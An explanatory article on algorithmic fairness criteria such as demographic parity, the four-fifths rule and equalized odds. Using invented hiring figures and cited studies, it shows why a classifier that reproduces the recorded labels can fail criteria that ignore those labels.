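# Fairness criteria that ignore the true labels, and why a perfect classifier can fail them

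## Classifiers, labels and base rates

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that make or guide decisions about people treat them fairly. Such systems sort job applications, approve loans and rate defendants' risk of another arrest. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) traces similar work back to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to study the fairness of educational tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the present literature took off in 2016 with a public dispute over a risk tool that American courts use. Much of that literature consists of numerical tests. Each test calculates some quantity separately for different groups, such as women and men or ethnic groups, and compares the results.

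Some of these tests compare only how often a system selects people from each group, without considering whether the decisions were correct. Demographic parity, which holds when the groups have equal selection rates, is the best known among researchers. The four-fifths rule, from American discrimination law, is a looser version of the same idea. A system that makes no mistakes can fail both. Researchers disagree about whether that counts against the tests, and their disagreement depends on what "mistake" means.

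### From features to a decision

Strotherm, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in KI-Systemen*, use the example of a company that wants to hire software developers and receives more applications than its staff can read. The company's software takes facts from each application, such as final grades and years of experience, which are called features and written X. It then returns an output, written Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which is 1 for "suitable" and 0 for "unsuitable". The rule that leads from X to Ŷ is the classifier, and an output of 1 is called a positive.

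Many classifiers first compute a score, a number that is supposed to rise with the applicant's suitability, and then compare it with a threshold. The company's scores run from 0 to 100, and everyone above 80 counts as suitable. Raising the threshold shrinks the shortlist. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to interview an unsuitable applicant compared with missing a suitable one. In the standard textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) consider an ideal score that equals the true probability that an applicant with given features is suitable. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is one half, which gives the fewest errors. If interviewing an unsuitable applicant is much worse, the threshold should be higher.

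Nobody writes the scoring rule by hand. In supervised learning, the usual method, developers start from past cases for which the desired answer already exists. The company has files on earlier applicants and knows whom it hired and whom it turned away. It enters the first lot as "suitable" and the second as "unsuitable". That stored answer is the recorded label, Y. Training adjusts the classifier until its output agrees with the recorded label in as many cases as possible, and the developers then check the result on further cases that they kept out of the training. (Usage varies. Barocas and colleagues call Y the target and use "label" for the classifier's output.)

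A recorded label can be an event, a fact or a decision. For a loan, it may be whether the borrower repaid. For software that unlocks a phone, it is whose face is in front of the camera. In the hiring case, it is a recruiter's past decision, which may have been wrong or prejudiced. Strotherm and colleagues stress that a label of this last kind need not express any underlying truth, and that people's view of a system's fairness depends heavily on whether they trust the labels.

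*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier "perfect" if it commits no error, so that Ŷ = Y in every case. An error here is a mismatch with the recorded label, because the data contain nothing else to compare the output with. If the labels are a careless recruiter's decisions, a classifier that reproduces all of them is therefore perfect. This is easy to forget because researchers often call Y the "true label" or the "ground truth".

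Perfection in this sense is also very rare. If two applicants have the same grades and years of experience but different labels, no fixed rule that uses those features alone can classify both correctly. Perfect prediction is possible only if, for every combination of features, the probability of a positive label is exactly 0 or 1. Mitchell and colleagues call that condition "utopian". The perfect classifier is still useful as a limiting case, because any difference between groups that remains when there are no errors must have some other source.

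### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the developer jobs, 600 men and 400 women. The recorded label is "suitable" for 360 of the men and 160 of the women. Everything that follows uses these invented numbers.

The group variable, written A, is sex here, but it could be any protected characteristic. American law protects race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth, among others. Using two groups keeps the arithmetic short, but a real audit would look at more. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, point out that comparing women with men cannot reveal unfair treatment of non-binary people, and that separate checks by sex and by race can both miss a harm that falls on black women in particular.

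A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. It is 60% for the men (360 out of 600) and 40% for the women (160 out of 400). Hertweck and Heitz note that the base rate is a property of the population, not of the decision system.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier marks positive, so it is a property of the system. A company that selected 60 of 600 men and 40 of 400 women would have a selection rate of 10% for both groups, even though it selected 50% more men than women.

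The remaining terms all concern mistakes, so they need a classifier that makes some. Suppose the developers build a reasonably good one, with these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Labelled suitable, selected (true positives) | 288 | 128 |
| Labelled suitable, rejected (false negatives) | 72 | 32 |
| Labelled unsuitable, selected (false positives) | 48 | 48 |
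| Labelled unsuitable, rejected (true negatives) | 192 | 192 |
| Selection rate | 336 of 600 = 56% | 176 of 400 = 44% |
| True positive rate | 288 of 360 = 80% | 128 of 160 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 48 of 240 = 20% | 48 of 240 = 20% |
| Precision | 288 of 336 = 86% | 128 of 176 = 73% |

The true positive rate is the share selected among people with the label "suitable". The false positive rate is the share selected among people with the label "unsuitable". Precision is the share with the label "suitable" among the people the classifier selected. The denominators are easy to mix up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly gives the false positive rate as a share of everyone the system predicted to have the trait. That quantity is one minus precision, usually called the false discovery rate. For the women in the table, the false discovery rate is 27% and the false positive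 rate is 20%.

It may look strange that the two sexes have identical error rates and such different precision. Each group happens to contain 240 people labelled unsuitable, and in each group 48 of them get through. Among the men, those 48 sit alongside 288 correct selections, and among the women alongside only 128. In general, for a group with base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR,

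precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

The denominator is the group's selection rate. Substituting 0.8, 0.2 and the two base rates gives the precisions of 86% and 73%. Only the base rate p differs between the sexes, so it accounts for the whole gap in precision.

### Statistical independence

Two quantities are statistically independent when learning one of them leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. The symbol is ⊥. Written out, U ⊥ V means that

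P(U = u | V = v) = P(U = u)

for all values u and v, where the upright bar reads "given".

Among the 1,000 applicants, the recorded label and sex fail this condition. An applicant picked at random has a 52% chance (520 in 1,000) of being labelled "suitable", but the chance is 60% for a man and 40% for a woman. Knowing the label also changes the probability that an applicant is a man, since men make up 60% of all applicants but 69% of those labelled suitable.

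Two quantities can depend on each other overall and still be independent within smaller groups of people. U ⊥ V | W means that, among people with the same value of W, learning V doesn't change the probabilities for U. The classifier in the table selects 56% of the men and 44% of the women, so its output depends on sex overall. But it selects 80% of applicants labelled suitable and 20% of those labelled unsuitable, for men and women alike, so its output is independent of sex given the label.

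All of this concerns frequencies, not how the classifier arrives at its output. Deleting the column that records sex does not make the output independent of sex, because other features carry the same information. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such feature reveals little about a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a good guess. Strotherm and colleagues describe an Amazon system for rating applicants to software jobs. The applications did not state the applicant's sex explicitly, but the system gave lower scores to CVs whose wording suggested a woman, and Amazon stopped the project.

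### Three families of criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for comparing groups. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to three families, and each family is an independence statement about the same three variables, A, Y and Ŷ:

- Independence holds when the output is statistically independent of the group: Ŷ ⊥ A.
- Separation holds when the output is independent of the group among people with the same recorded label: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.
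- Sufficiency holds when the recorded label is independent of the group among people with the same output: Y ⊥ A | Ŷ.

"Independence" is a slightly unfortunate name for the first family, since all three families use statistical independence, but the name is now standard.

For a yes-or-no classifier, the three families are conditions on the rates in the table. Independence requires equal selection rates across groups. Separation requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Sufficiency requires equal precision and, among the people the classifier rejects, an equal share of true negatives. The classifier in the table satisfies separation but fails independence, because its selection rates are 56% and 44%, and sufficiency, because its precision is 86% for one group and 73% for the other.

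The 2016 dispute over COMPAS set the second family of criteria against the third. COMPAS scores defendants for the risk that they will offend again, so a "positive" is bad news for the defendant. ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk, which is a gap in false positive rates. Northpointe, the developer, answered that about the same proportion of high-risk defendants of each race were arrested again, which is equal precision. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the two standards cannot both hold in full when base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect. Both sides, however, relied on a label, the record of later arrests.

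Of the three families of criteria, only independence can be checked without labels. To check separation or sufficiency, an auditor has to know each person's recorded label. To check independence, the auditor needs only each applicant's sex and the decision, which give the two rates to compare (336 of 600 and 176 of 400). This matters in practice because labels are often missing. Nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released, but an auditor can count how often courts detain people of each race.

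Whether a classifier passes or fails a fairness criterion proves little about whether its decisions are fair. Barocas and colleagues hold that none of the three criteria can prove that a system is fair, and that a blatantly unfair system can satisfy any one of them. For instance, a company could meet independence exactly by choosing carefully among the men and picking women at random, at the same rate.

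If the classifier in the table were perfect, it would select the 360 men and 160 women labelled "suitable" and nobody else. Its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate zero for both sexes. The selection rates would equal the base rates, 60% for the men and 40% for the women, so a man in this pool would be 1.5 times as likely as a woman to reach the next round.

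## The criteria that use no labels

The imperfect classifier selects 56% of men and 44% of women. These rates can be compared in several ways, which do not always lead to the same conclusion about fairness.

### Differences, ratios and head counts

Demographic parity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

for every pair of groups a and b. The usual measure of a violation is the difference between the two rates, which is 12 percentage points here. Exact equality is rare and sometimes impossible. The classifier selects 512 people, and no split of 512 places between 600 men and 400 women gives both sexes the same rate. The closest is 307 men and 205 women. In practice, as Grazioso and colleagues note, auditors choose the largest gap they will tolerate.

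The impact ratio divides the rates instead. For the women it is 44/56, or 0.79. The four-fifths rule requires at least 0.8, so the classifier narrowly fails. If the company selected four more women, their rate would rise to 45% and the classifier would pass. To match the men's rate, the company would have to select 48 more women than it does now.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, write the rule as a pair of inequalities:

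δ × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) and δ × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a),

with δ = 0.8. Raising δ to 1 gives demographic parity. Because there are two inequalities, a shortfall on either side violates the rule. Strotherm and colleagues describe a one-sided version in which the protected group's rate is always the numerator. A company that selected 60% of the women and 30% of the men would pass that version with a ratio of 2.

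The ratio of two selection rates can indicate a large disparity when the difference between them is small, and vice versa. Selection rates of 6% and 3% are only three points apart, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 90% and 75% are 15 points apart, but their ratio is 0.83, which passes. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. In the second case, the company rejects 10% of one group and 25% of the other, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.4, while the difference is still 15 points.

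Equal selection parity requires the company to select as many women as men, however many of each apply. With 512 places, that means 256 of each, or 43% of the men and 64% of the women, so the men's impact ratio is now 0.67. Strotherm and colleagues list this criterion under independence because it ignores the labels. Strictly speaking, though, selecting equal numbers makes the output depend on sex whenever the groups differ in size.

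The ratio is older than the research on algorithms. American agencies adopted the four-fifths rule for employment tests in 1978. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) credits the definition of demographic parity to a 2009 paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, among others. Calders and Verwer published methods for training classifiers under such a constraint in 2010. Kamiran and Calders altered the training data, for instance by changing some labels, so that ordinary training would produce closer selection rates. Feldman and colleagues brought the four-fifths rule into machine learning in 2015.

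Dwork and colleagues had already criticized the criterion in 2012, under the name statistical parity, arguing that it leaves too much room for abuse. Strotherm and colleagues retell two of their objections with the hiring example. A hostile company could deliberately shortlist weak female candidates, reject them after the interview and cite them as a warning against fairness rules. Or it could turn away every woman with children and select enough other women to meet the criterion.

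### Parity at every threshold

Demographic parity compares final decisions, but the company's software computes a score first, and parity at one threshold may not hold at another. Suppose 300 men and 200 women score above 80, which is half of each group, but 180 men and 40 women score above 90. With the threshold at 80, demographic parity holds exactly. If the company then has fewer vacancies and raises the threshold to 90, it selects 30% of the men and 10% of the women.

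*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a stricter criterion, strong demographic parity, which requires the score itself to be independent of the group. The scores then have the same distribution among men and women, so the selection rates are equal wherever the company sets the threshold.

Constraints on yes-or-no decisions are awkward to build into training, so developers often require equal average scores across groups instead. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, calls this the weak form of demographic parity. It guarantees very little about selection rates. If half the men score 60, the other half score 100 and every woman scores 80, the averages are equal, but a company that selects everyone above 80 would take half the men and no women.

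Jiang and colleagues measure violations of the strict criterion by averaging the gap in selection rates over every possible threshold. In the same example, the software would select everybody at thresholds below 60, so the gap is zero. Between 60 and 80 it would select all the women and half the men, and between 80 and 100 it would select half the men and none of the women. The gap is therefore 50 percentage points over two-fifths of the scale and zero over the rest, so the average is 20 percentage points.

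Jiang and colleagues prove that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to reproduce the other's. In the example, every man's score has to move by 20 points, a fifth of the scale. They also prove that this distance equals the share of decisions that the move would change if the threshold were equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. A developer can use this to find the common distribution that all groups can reach with the fewest changed decisions. The assumption about the threshold matters because a company that will always select above 80 has little reason to care about gaps between the groups at a threshold of 20.

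The strict criterion fits best when the model's output is itself the decision. When an insurer's model outputs a price, for example, there is no threshold at which to compare selection rates. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) applies a closely related distance to insurance, one that is zero exactly when the groups' scores have the same distribution.

### Several outcomes, several groups

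Many decisions have more than two outcomes. Suppose the company splits its 512 selected applicants into those it interviews now and those it puts on a reserve list:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 240 (40%) | 160 (40%) |
| Reserve list | 96 (16%) | 16 (4%) |
| Rejected | 264 (44%) | 224 (56%) |

Grazioso and colleagues extend demographic parity by requiring P(Ŷ = k | A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | A = b) for every outcome k and every pair of groups a and b. They measure the largest gap in the table, which is 12 points here. An auditor who reduced the decision to "interview or not" would find no gap.

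Such reductions are common because most software for measuring fairness is built for yes-or-no decisions. Grazioso and colleagues tested how these reductions affect the results. They trained random forests, a standard type of classifier, on two public datasets with three classes each. Then they measured the disparities in three ways: on the full set of classes, on the same predictions reduced to one class against the rest, and on new classifiers trained with only two classes.

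One dataset was Adult, a collection of American census records, in which they sorted people by income and education. The full measure gave a demographic parity gap between the sexes of 0.32. When they compared only "low income and low education" with everything else, the gap was 0.05, and it fell to 0.02 for a classifier trained on that simpler task. The other dataset recorded whether students had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, and the groups combined gender with international status. The full gap was 0.48, while a classifier trained on "enrolled or not" had a gap of 0.24. Across all the fairness measures they tried, including those that use labels, reducing the task to two classes understated disparities by up to 0.4. It overstated them less often, by up to 0.16.

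For demographic parity, part of this result follows from arithmetic. The gap for one outcome cannot exceed the largest gap over all outcomes, so reducing a given set of predictions to one class can hide a disparity but cannot create one. An auditor can recover the full measure by repeating the reduction for every class and keeping the largest gap. Training a new two-class classifier is riskier because the auditor then measures a different system from the one in use. On Adult, this produced a gap of 0.34 for one of the classes, when the true gap was 0.32.

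The extension to more groups addresses harm that separate checks by sex and by race can miss, such as harm to black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Grazioso and colleagues respond by treating each combination of characteristics as a separate group. However, the number of combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added, and many contain too few people to estimate a rate reliably. Kearns and colleagues therefore give less weight to disparities affecting small groups.

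### Conditional parity and the Berkeley admissions

An employer may reply that a raw comparison of men and women ignores what the job requires. Conditional demographic parity takes up this reply. It requires equal selection rates among people who share some factor R that the auditor accepts as legitimate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, R = r) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, R = r) for every value r.

Suppose that 540 of the male applicants and 240 of the female applicants have a degree in computer science, and that the classifier's selections break down like this:

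| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With the degree | 324 of 540 = 60% | 144 of 240 = 60% |
| Without the degree | 12 of 60 = 20% | 32 of 160 = 20% |
| All applicants | 336 of 600 = 56% | 176 of 400 = 44% |

The classifier still fails demographic parity and the four-fifths rule, but it satisfies conditional parity exactly. The whole 12-point gap arises because a larger share of men have the degree.

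The criterion still uses no label, but if R is the recorded label, its formula becomes that of separation, which does use one. Somebody has to decide what R may be, and the best-known case in the literature shows how much depends on that decision.

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). The gap is 9.6 points and the impact ratio is 0.78, so the figures fail both demographic parity and the four-fifths threshold. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) compared men and women department by department and found no significant difference in admission rates. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the committees showed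 no pattern of discrimination and attributed the overall gap to wider social biases. A gap that appears in the total and vanishes within every subgroup is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Many textbooks and papers stop here and treat the department as the obviously correct factor. The statistician William Kruskal disagreed in an exchange with Bickel printed in 1977. He pointed out that comparing applicants within departments can mislead if something unrecorded influences both where people apply and whether they get in. His example was the applicant's state of residence.

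For example, suppose all the women who apply to one department live in California, but only half the men do. The committee admits 60% of the Californian men, 20% of the other men and 40% of the women. Its admission rate is then 40% for both sexes, so it passes conditional parity, even though a Californian woman has a much lower chance of admission than a Californian man.

Bhadane and colleagues examined whether the Berkeley data can rule out such hidden factors, using the records of the six largest departments. They relied on an inequality that must hold if sex has no direct effect on admission:

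max over d of [ max over s of P(D = d, admitted | s) + max over s of P(D = d, rejected | s) ] ≤ 1,

where D is the department and s the applicant's sex. The data satisfied it in every one of a million simulated draws. This does not clear the committees. It means only that some explanation without direct discrimination fits the figures, and explanations with discrimination fit them too. Bhadane and colleagues call the question "undecidable" from these data. The inequality is also hard to violate. It can fail only if the share of men and the share of women who apply to one department add up to more than 100%, so applicants who spread over several departments will nearly always satisfy it.

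Even complete data would not settle whether the department is a legitimate factor. An admissions committee cannot control who applies to it, but the university decides how many places each department has, and a critic could ask why the departments that attract women have so few. Grazioso and colleagues describe the choice of factor as a normative decision and compare it to the justification an employer must give under European law when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. They also warn that a factor that stands in for the group can mask a disparity. In the extreme case, where all the men have one value of R and all the women another, conditional parity holds trivially because no man can be compared with a woman who has the same value.

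### Hiding the group

Fairness through unawareness, the rule that a classifier must not see the group, does not equalise selection rates, though people often confuse it with demographic parity. Suppose the company deletes the column for sex and selects everyone with a computer science degree. It selects 90% of the men and 60% of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.67, which is worse than that of the classifier in the table.

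The developers could go further and delete every feature associated with sex, but Charpentier points out that each deletion also removes information the classifier needs. He adds that without the sensitive column nobody can measure the disparity or correct it. In one of his examples, a single threshold marks 2 of 8 people in one group and 12 of 16 in the other as positive. Separate thresholds bring both rates to 50%, but applying them requires knowing each person's group. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) note in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that a feature may mean different things in different groups, and then a classifier that uses group membership can treat people more fairly than one that doesn't.

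### Is counterfactual fairness the same thing?

The relation to counterfactual fairness is harder to settle. Kusner and colleagues proposed this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), and it concerns individuals. A classifier satisfies it if each applicant would have had the same chance of selection as a member of the other group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

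The arrow stands for an imagined change of group. To calculate the right-hand side, we need a causal model of how sex influences the features, together with background factors U that sex does not influence. We infer a man's background factors from his application, work out what his application would have looked like if he had been a woman, and run the classifier on the result.

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to demographic parity. The output of a counterfactually fair classifier depends only on the background factors. Those factors are independent of sex, so the output is too, which means the classifier satisfies demographic parity. Conversely, given any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, we can treat its output as the background factor and define a new classifier that returns this factor. An imagined change of sex doesn't change the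 factor, so the new classifier is counterfactually fair, even though it makes the same decisions as the original.

They also compared two simple methods for demographic parity with three algorithms for counterfactual fairness, using data about law students and two other datasets. The simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster.

Silva (2024) rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He accepts the first half of the argument only for the special case where the classifier uses only background factors that are independent of sex. Suppose the men who apply happen to be older than the women. Sex does not cause age, so a classifier that selects by age can be counterfactually fair and still select more men.

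He mainly argues against the converse, using a counterexample. Suppose the software standardises each applicant's test score by subtracting the average for the applicant's sex and dividing by that group's standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the standardised scores have the same distribution for men and women, and parity holds at every threshold. If the company selects everyone above 0.8, a man who is one standard deviation above the male average gets in. Whether he would have got in as a woman depends on the correlation between the standardised score a person gets as a man and the one the same person would have got as a woman. If the correlation is 1, he still gets in. If it is 0.5, his chance is about 36%. The classifier is therefore counterfactually fair in the first case and unfair in the second, even though its selection rates are the same in both. No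 data can reveal the correlation, because nobody can observe the same person as both a man and a woman.

Silva argues that Rosenblatt and Witter go wrong when they declare the output to be a background factor, because naming a classifier's output U does not make it a cause in the world. He also objects to their experiments because one of the three algorithms they tested was just a classifier without the protected columns, which he considers the opposite of what Kusner and colleagues intended.

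Silva is right about the general claim. Rosenblatt and Witter themselves acknowledge an earlier proof that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem covers the case where one may choose the causal model freely, and the definition then excludes very little. This is a fair warning about how easily a developer could claim counterfactual fairness, but it does not make the two criteria equivalent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats the equivalence as established, despite the reply.

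Later work has looked for conditions under which the criteria coincide. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that, under its causal model, counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity conditional on a quantity calculated from the applicant's features and group.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, find that the group fairness criterion that counterfactual fairness corresponds to depends on why the group and the recorded label are associated in the data. They assume that neither causes the other. If they are associated because group membership affects who enters the dataset, counterfactual fairness can correspond to separation or to sufficiency, depending on whether selection also depends on the label or on the features. If the association comes from errors in the label,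 counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity. Their example of such errors is a tool that predicts crime from records of prosecution, in a place where race affects whether the police report an offence but not whether someone commits one.

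## Why a perfect classifier fails

A classifier that returns the recorded label in every case has selection rates equal to the base rates. If Ŷ = Y, then for any two groups a and b

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a),

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) = P(Y = 1 | A = b).

The left-hand sides are equal to each other exactly when the right-hand sides are, so a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity if the groups have the same base rate and fails it if they don't. The argument also covers labels with more than two values. For a perfect classifier, Ŷ and Y are the same variable, so Ŷ ⊥ A and Y ⊥ A are the same statement.

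With base rates of 60% and 40%, the perfect classifier has a gap of 20 points and an impact ratio of 0.67, compared with 12 points and 0.79 for the imperfect one. Correcting all 200 of the imperfect classifier's mistakes would move it further from parity.

The proof does not depend on how the classifier works. The result is the same whether the classifier uses grades alone or each applicant's sex directly, because the whole gap is already in the labels.

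Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the version of this argument that later papers cite. In their example, the label is whether a borrower defaults on a loan. If default rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out the ideal predictor, which in their view "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". Grazioso and colleagues give a medical example, in which a disease is more common in one sex and doctors do not want a test to find it equally often in both.

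### When the labels allow a pass

Groups rarely have identical base rates, so a perfect classifier will nearly always fail strict demographic parity. An auditor who tolerates a gap of five percentage points will pass the classifier whenever the groups' base rates are within five points of each other.

The four-fifths rule is less strict. The perfect classifier fails it when the smaller base rate is less than 0.8 times the larger one. Since 60% of the men are suitable (here and below, "suitable" means labelled suitable), the classifier would pass with any base rate from 48% to 75% among the women. The women's base rate is 40%, so at least 32 more of them would have to be suitable.

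Some auditors compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the applicants. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that the two shares match exactly when the selection rates are equal, so this test is equivalent to demographic parity. The perfect classifier fails it too, since men make up 60% of the applicants but 69% of the people it selects.

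A perfect classifier can fail equal selection parity even when the base rates are the same. If 60% of the women were suitable as well, it would select 360 men (60% of 600) and 240 women (60% of 400). It would select 360 of each only if 90% of the women were suitable.

Perfect classifiers hardly ever exist, but the same problem affects an ideal score, one equal to the true probability that an applicant with given features and a given sex is suitable. The average of this score within a group is the group's base rate. On the company's scale from 0 to 100, the men therefore average 60 and the women 40, so the score fails even the weak form of demographic parity.

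Conditional demographic parity is different, because the result depends on the factor R. The perfect classifier fails if the label still depends on the group among people with the same value of R, and passes otherwise. Suppose 360 of the men and 80 of the women hold a programming certificate, and the suitable applicants are distributed like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, with the certificate | 288 of 360 = 80% | 64 of 80 = 80% |
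| Suitable, without the certificate | 72 of 240 = 30% | 96 of 320 = 30% |
| Suitable, all applicants | 360 of 600 = 60% | 160 of 400 = 40% |

The perfect classifier selects all the suitable applicants and nobody else, so these percentages are also its selection rates. It satisfies conditional parity exactly but fails demographic parity by 20 points.

The perfect classifier can fail if the auditor conditions on a different attribute. If the auditor uses the computer science degree, which 540 of the men and 240 of the women have, the classifier passes only if exactly two-thirds of the degree holders of each sex and none of the other applicants are suitable. No other pair of rates shared by both sexes gives 360 suitable men and 160 suitable women.

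Conditioning can also make a perfect classifier fail when it would otherwise pass. Suppose half of each sex holds the certificate and half of each sex is suitable. Among people with the certificate, 80% of men and 60% of women are suitable. Among people without it, 20% of men and 40% of women are suitable. The perfect classifier then satisfies demographic parity but fails the conditional version.

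### Useless classifiers that pass

A company that rejects everybody satisfies demographic parity, since both groups' selection rates are zero. A company that interviews everybody also satisfies it, as does a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance, apart from chance differences between the groups.

Hardt and colleagues point out that demographic parity allows something worse than a lottery. A classifier can accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided the percentages match. In the hiring example, it could select all 360 suitable men and all 240 unsuitable women. It would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, yet it would select exactly 60% of each sex.

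This behaviour can be unintentional. Hardt and colleagues note that it can arise when there is little or no training data for one of the groups. A developer with thousands of files on men and a few dozen on women may choose well among the men and almost at random among the women. Separate thresholds for the two groups would still equalise their selection rates.

### Criteria that a perfect classifier always meets

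The perfect classifier satisfies separation whatever the base rates are. It returns "suitable" for everyone labeled "suitable" and "unsuitable" for everyone labeled "unsuitable". Its output is therefore constant once the label is fixed, which makes it independent of sex given the label. The true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Sufficiency holds by the same argument, with the label and output swapped. Everyone the classifier selects is suitable and everyone it rejects is unsuitable, so sex adds no information about the label once the output is known.

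This was a main reason Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, their name for separation. They wanted a criterion that always permits Ŷ = Y and becomes easier to meet as the classifier becomes more accurate. Equalized odds also prevents a developer from doing well only on the majority, because error rates must match in every group. They also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. A developer can meet either criterion without changing the trained model by adjusting its decisions afterwards, for instance with a separate threshold for each group.

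Equalized odds does not fix everything that is wrong with demographic parity. The table shows how three classifiers fare when the base rates are 60% and 40%:

| Classifier | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Lottery with equal chances | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Suitable men and unsuitable women | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Separation excludes the classifier that is wrong about every woman, because its true positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women. But it allows the lottery. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that a trivial predictor can always meet their criterion, so they look for the most accurate classifier that meets it. Sufficiency excludes the lottery, because 60% of the men it picks are suitable, compared with 40% of the women.

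A fairness criterion that the perfect classifier satisfies may still guarantee little. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that accuracy parity, which requires the same overall error rate in each group, is one such criterion. Grazioso and colleagues give an example in which two men and two women apply for a loan, and one person of each sex can repay. A bank that approves both men and rejects both women is right half the time for each sex, so it satisfies accuracy parity.

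Equalized odds and accuracy are compatible only when prediction is perfect. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) observe in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* that training for accuracy alone tends to produce sufficiency. They conclude that enforcing any criterion incompatible with sufficiency reduces accuracy. Equalized odds is one such criterion when base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect. Unlike the loss of accuracy from demographic parity, this loss disappears as prediction becomes perfect.

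### Equal selection rates and equal error rates together

An employer might hope to avoid choosing and satisfy independence and separation at once. For a yes-or-no label, this is possible only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is useless. Bargh and colleagues give a short proof. Under separation, all groups share one true positive rate and one false positive rate, so a group with base rate p has the selection rate

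p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Subtracting the selection rates of two groups with base rates p₀ and p₁ gives

(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR).

Independence requires this product to be zero, so at least one of its factors must be zero. If p₀ − p₁ is zero, the base rates are equal. If TPR − FPR is zero, the classifier selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, and its output contains no information about the label.

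For the imperfect classifier, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which matches its gap of 12 points. For the perfect classifier, the second bracket is 1, its largest possible value, so no classifier with equal error rates across groups can have a wider gap in selection rates. A developer who raises the true positive rate and lowers the false positive rate, while keeping both equal across groups, widens the gap.

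Bargh and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an invented bank that receives 8,000 mortgage applications, 6,000 from experienced workers and 2,000 from young ones. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones repay on time. Four possible classifiers have these rates, with experienced workers listed first:

| Classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
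|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Equal error rates | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% | 43% and 34% |
| Equal selection and true positive rates | 70% and 70% | 10% and 26% | 30% and 30% |
| Equal selection and false positive rates | 45% and 80% | 30% and 30% | 35% and 35% |

Only the lottery achieves all three equalities, and it rejects 70% of the people who would have repaid. Each of the other classifiers fails to achieve one. For example, the bank can combine equal selection rates with equal opportunity, but it then approves 26% of the young workers who will not repay on time and only 10% of the experienced workers who will not.

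There is a geometric way to see why the lottery is the only solution. Fix the selection rate at some value q and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The combinations open to a group lie on the straight line

TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + q/p,

whose slope depends on the group's base rate. Two groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, so the lines cross once. Bargh and colleagues show that they cross where both rates equal q, and a classifier at that point selects the same share of suitable and unsuitable people.

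### Equal selection rates and sufficiency together

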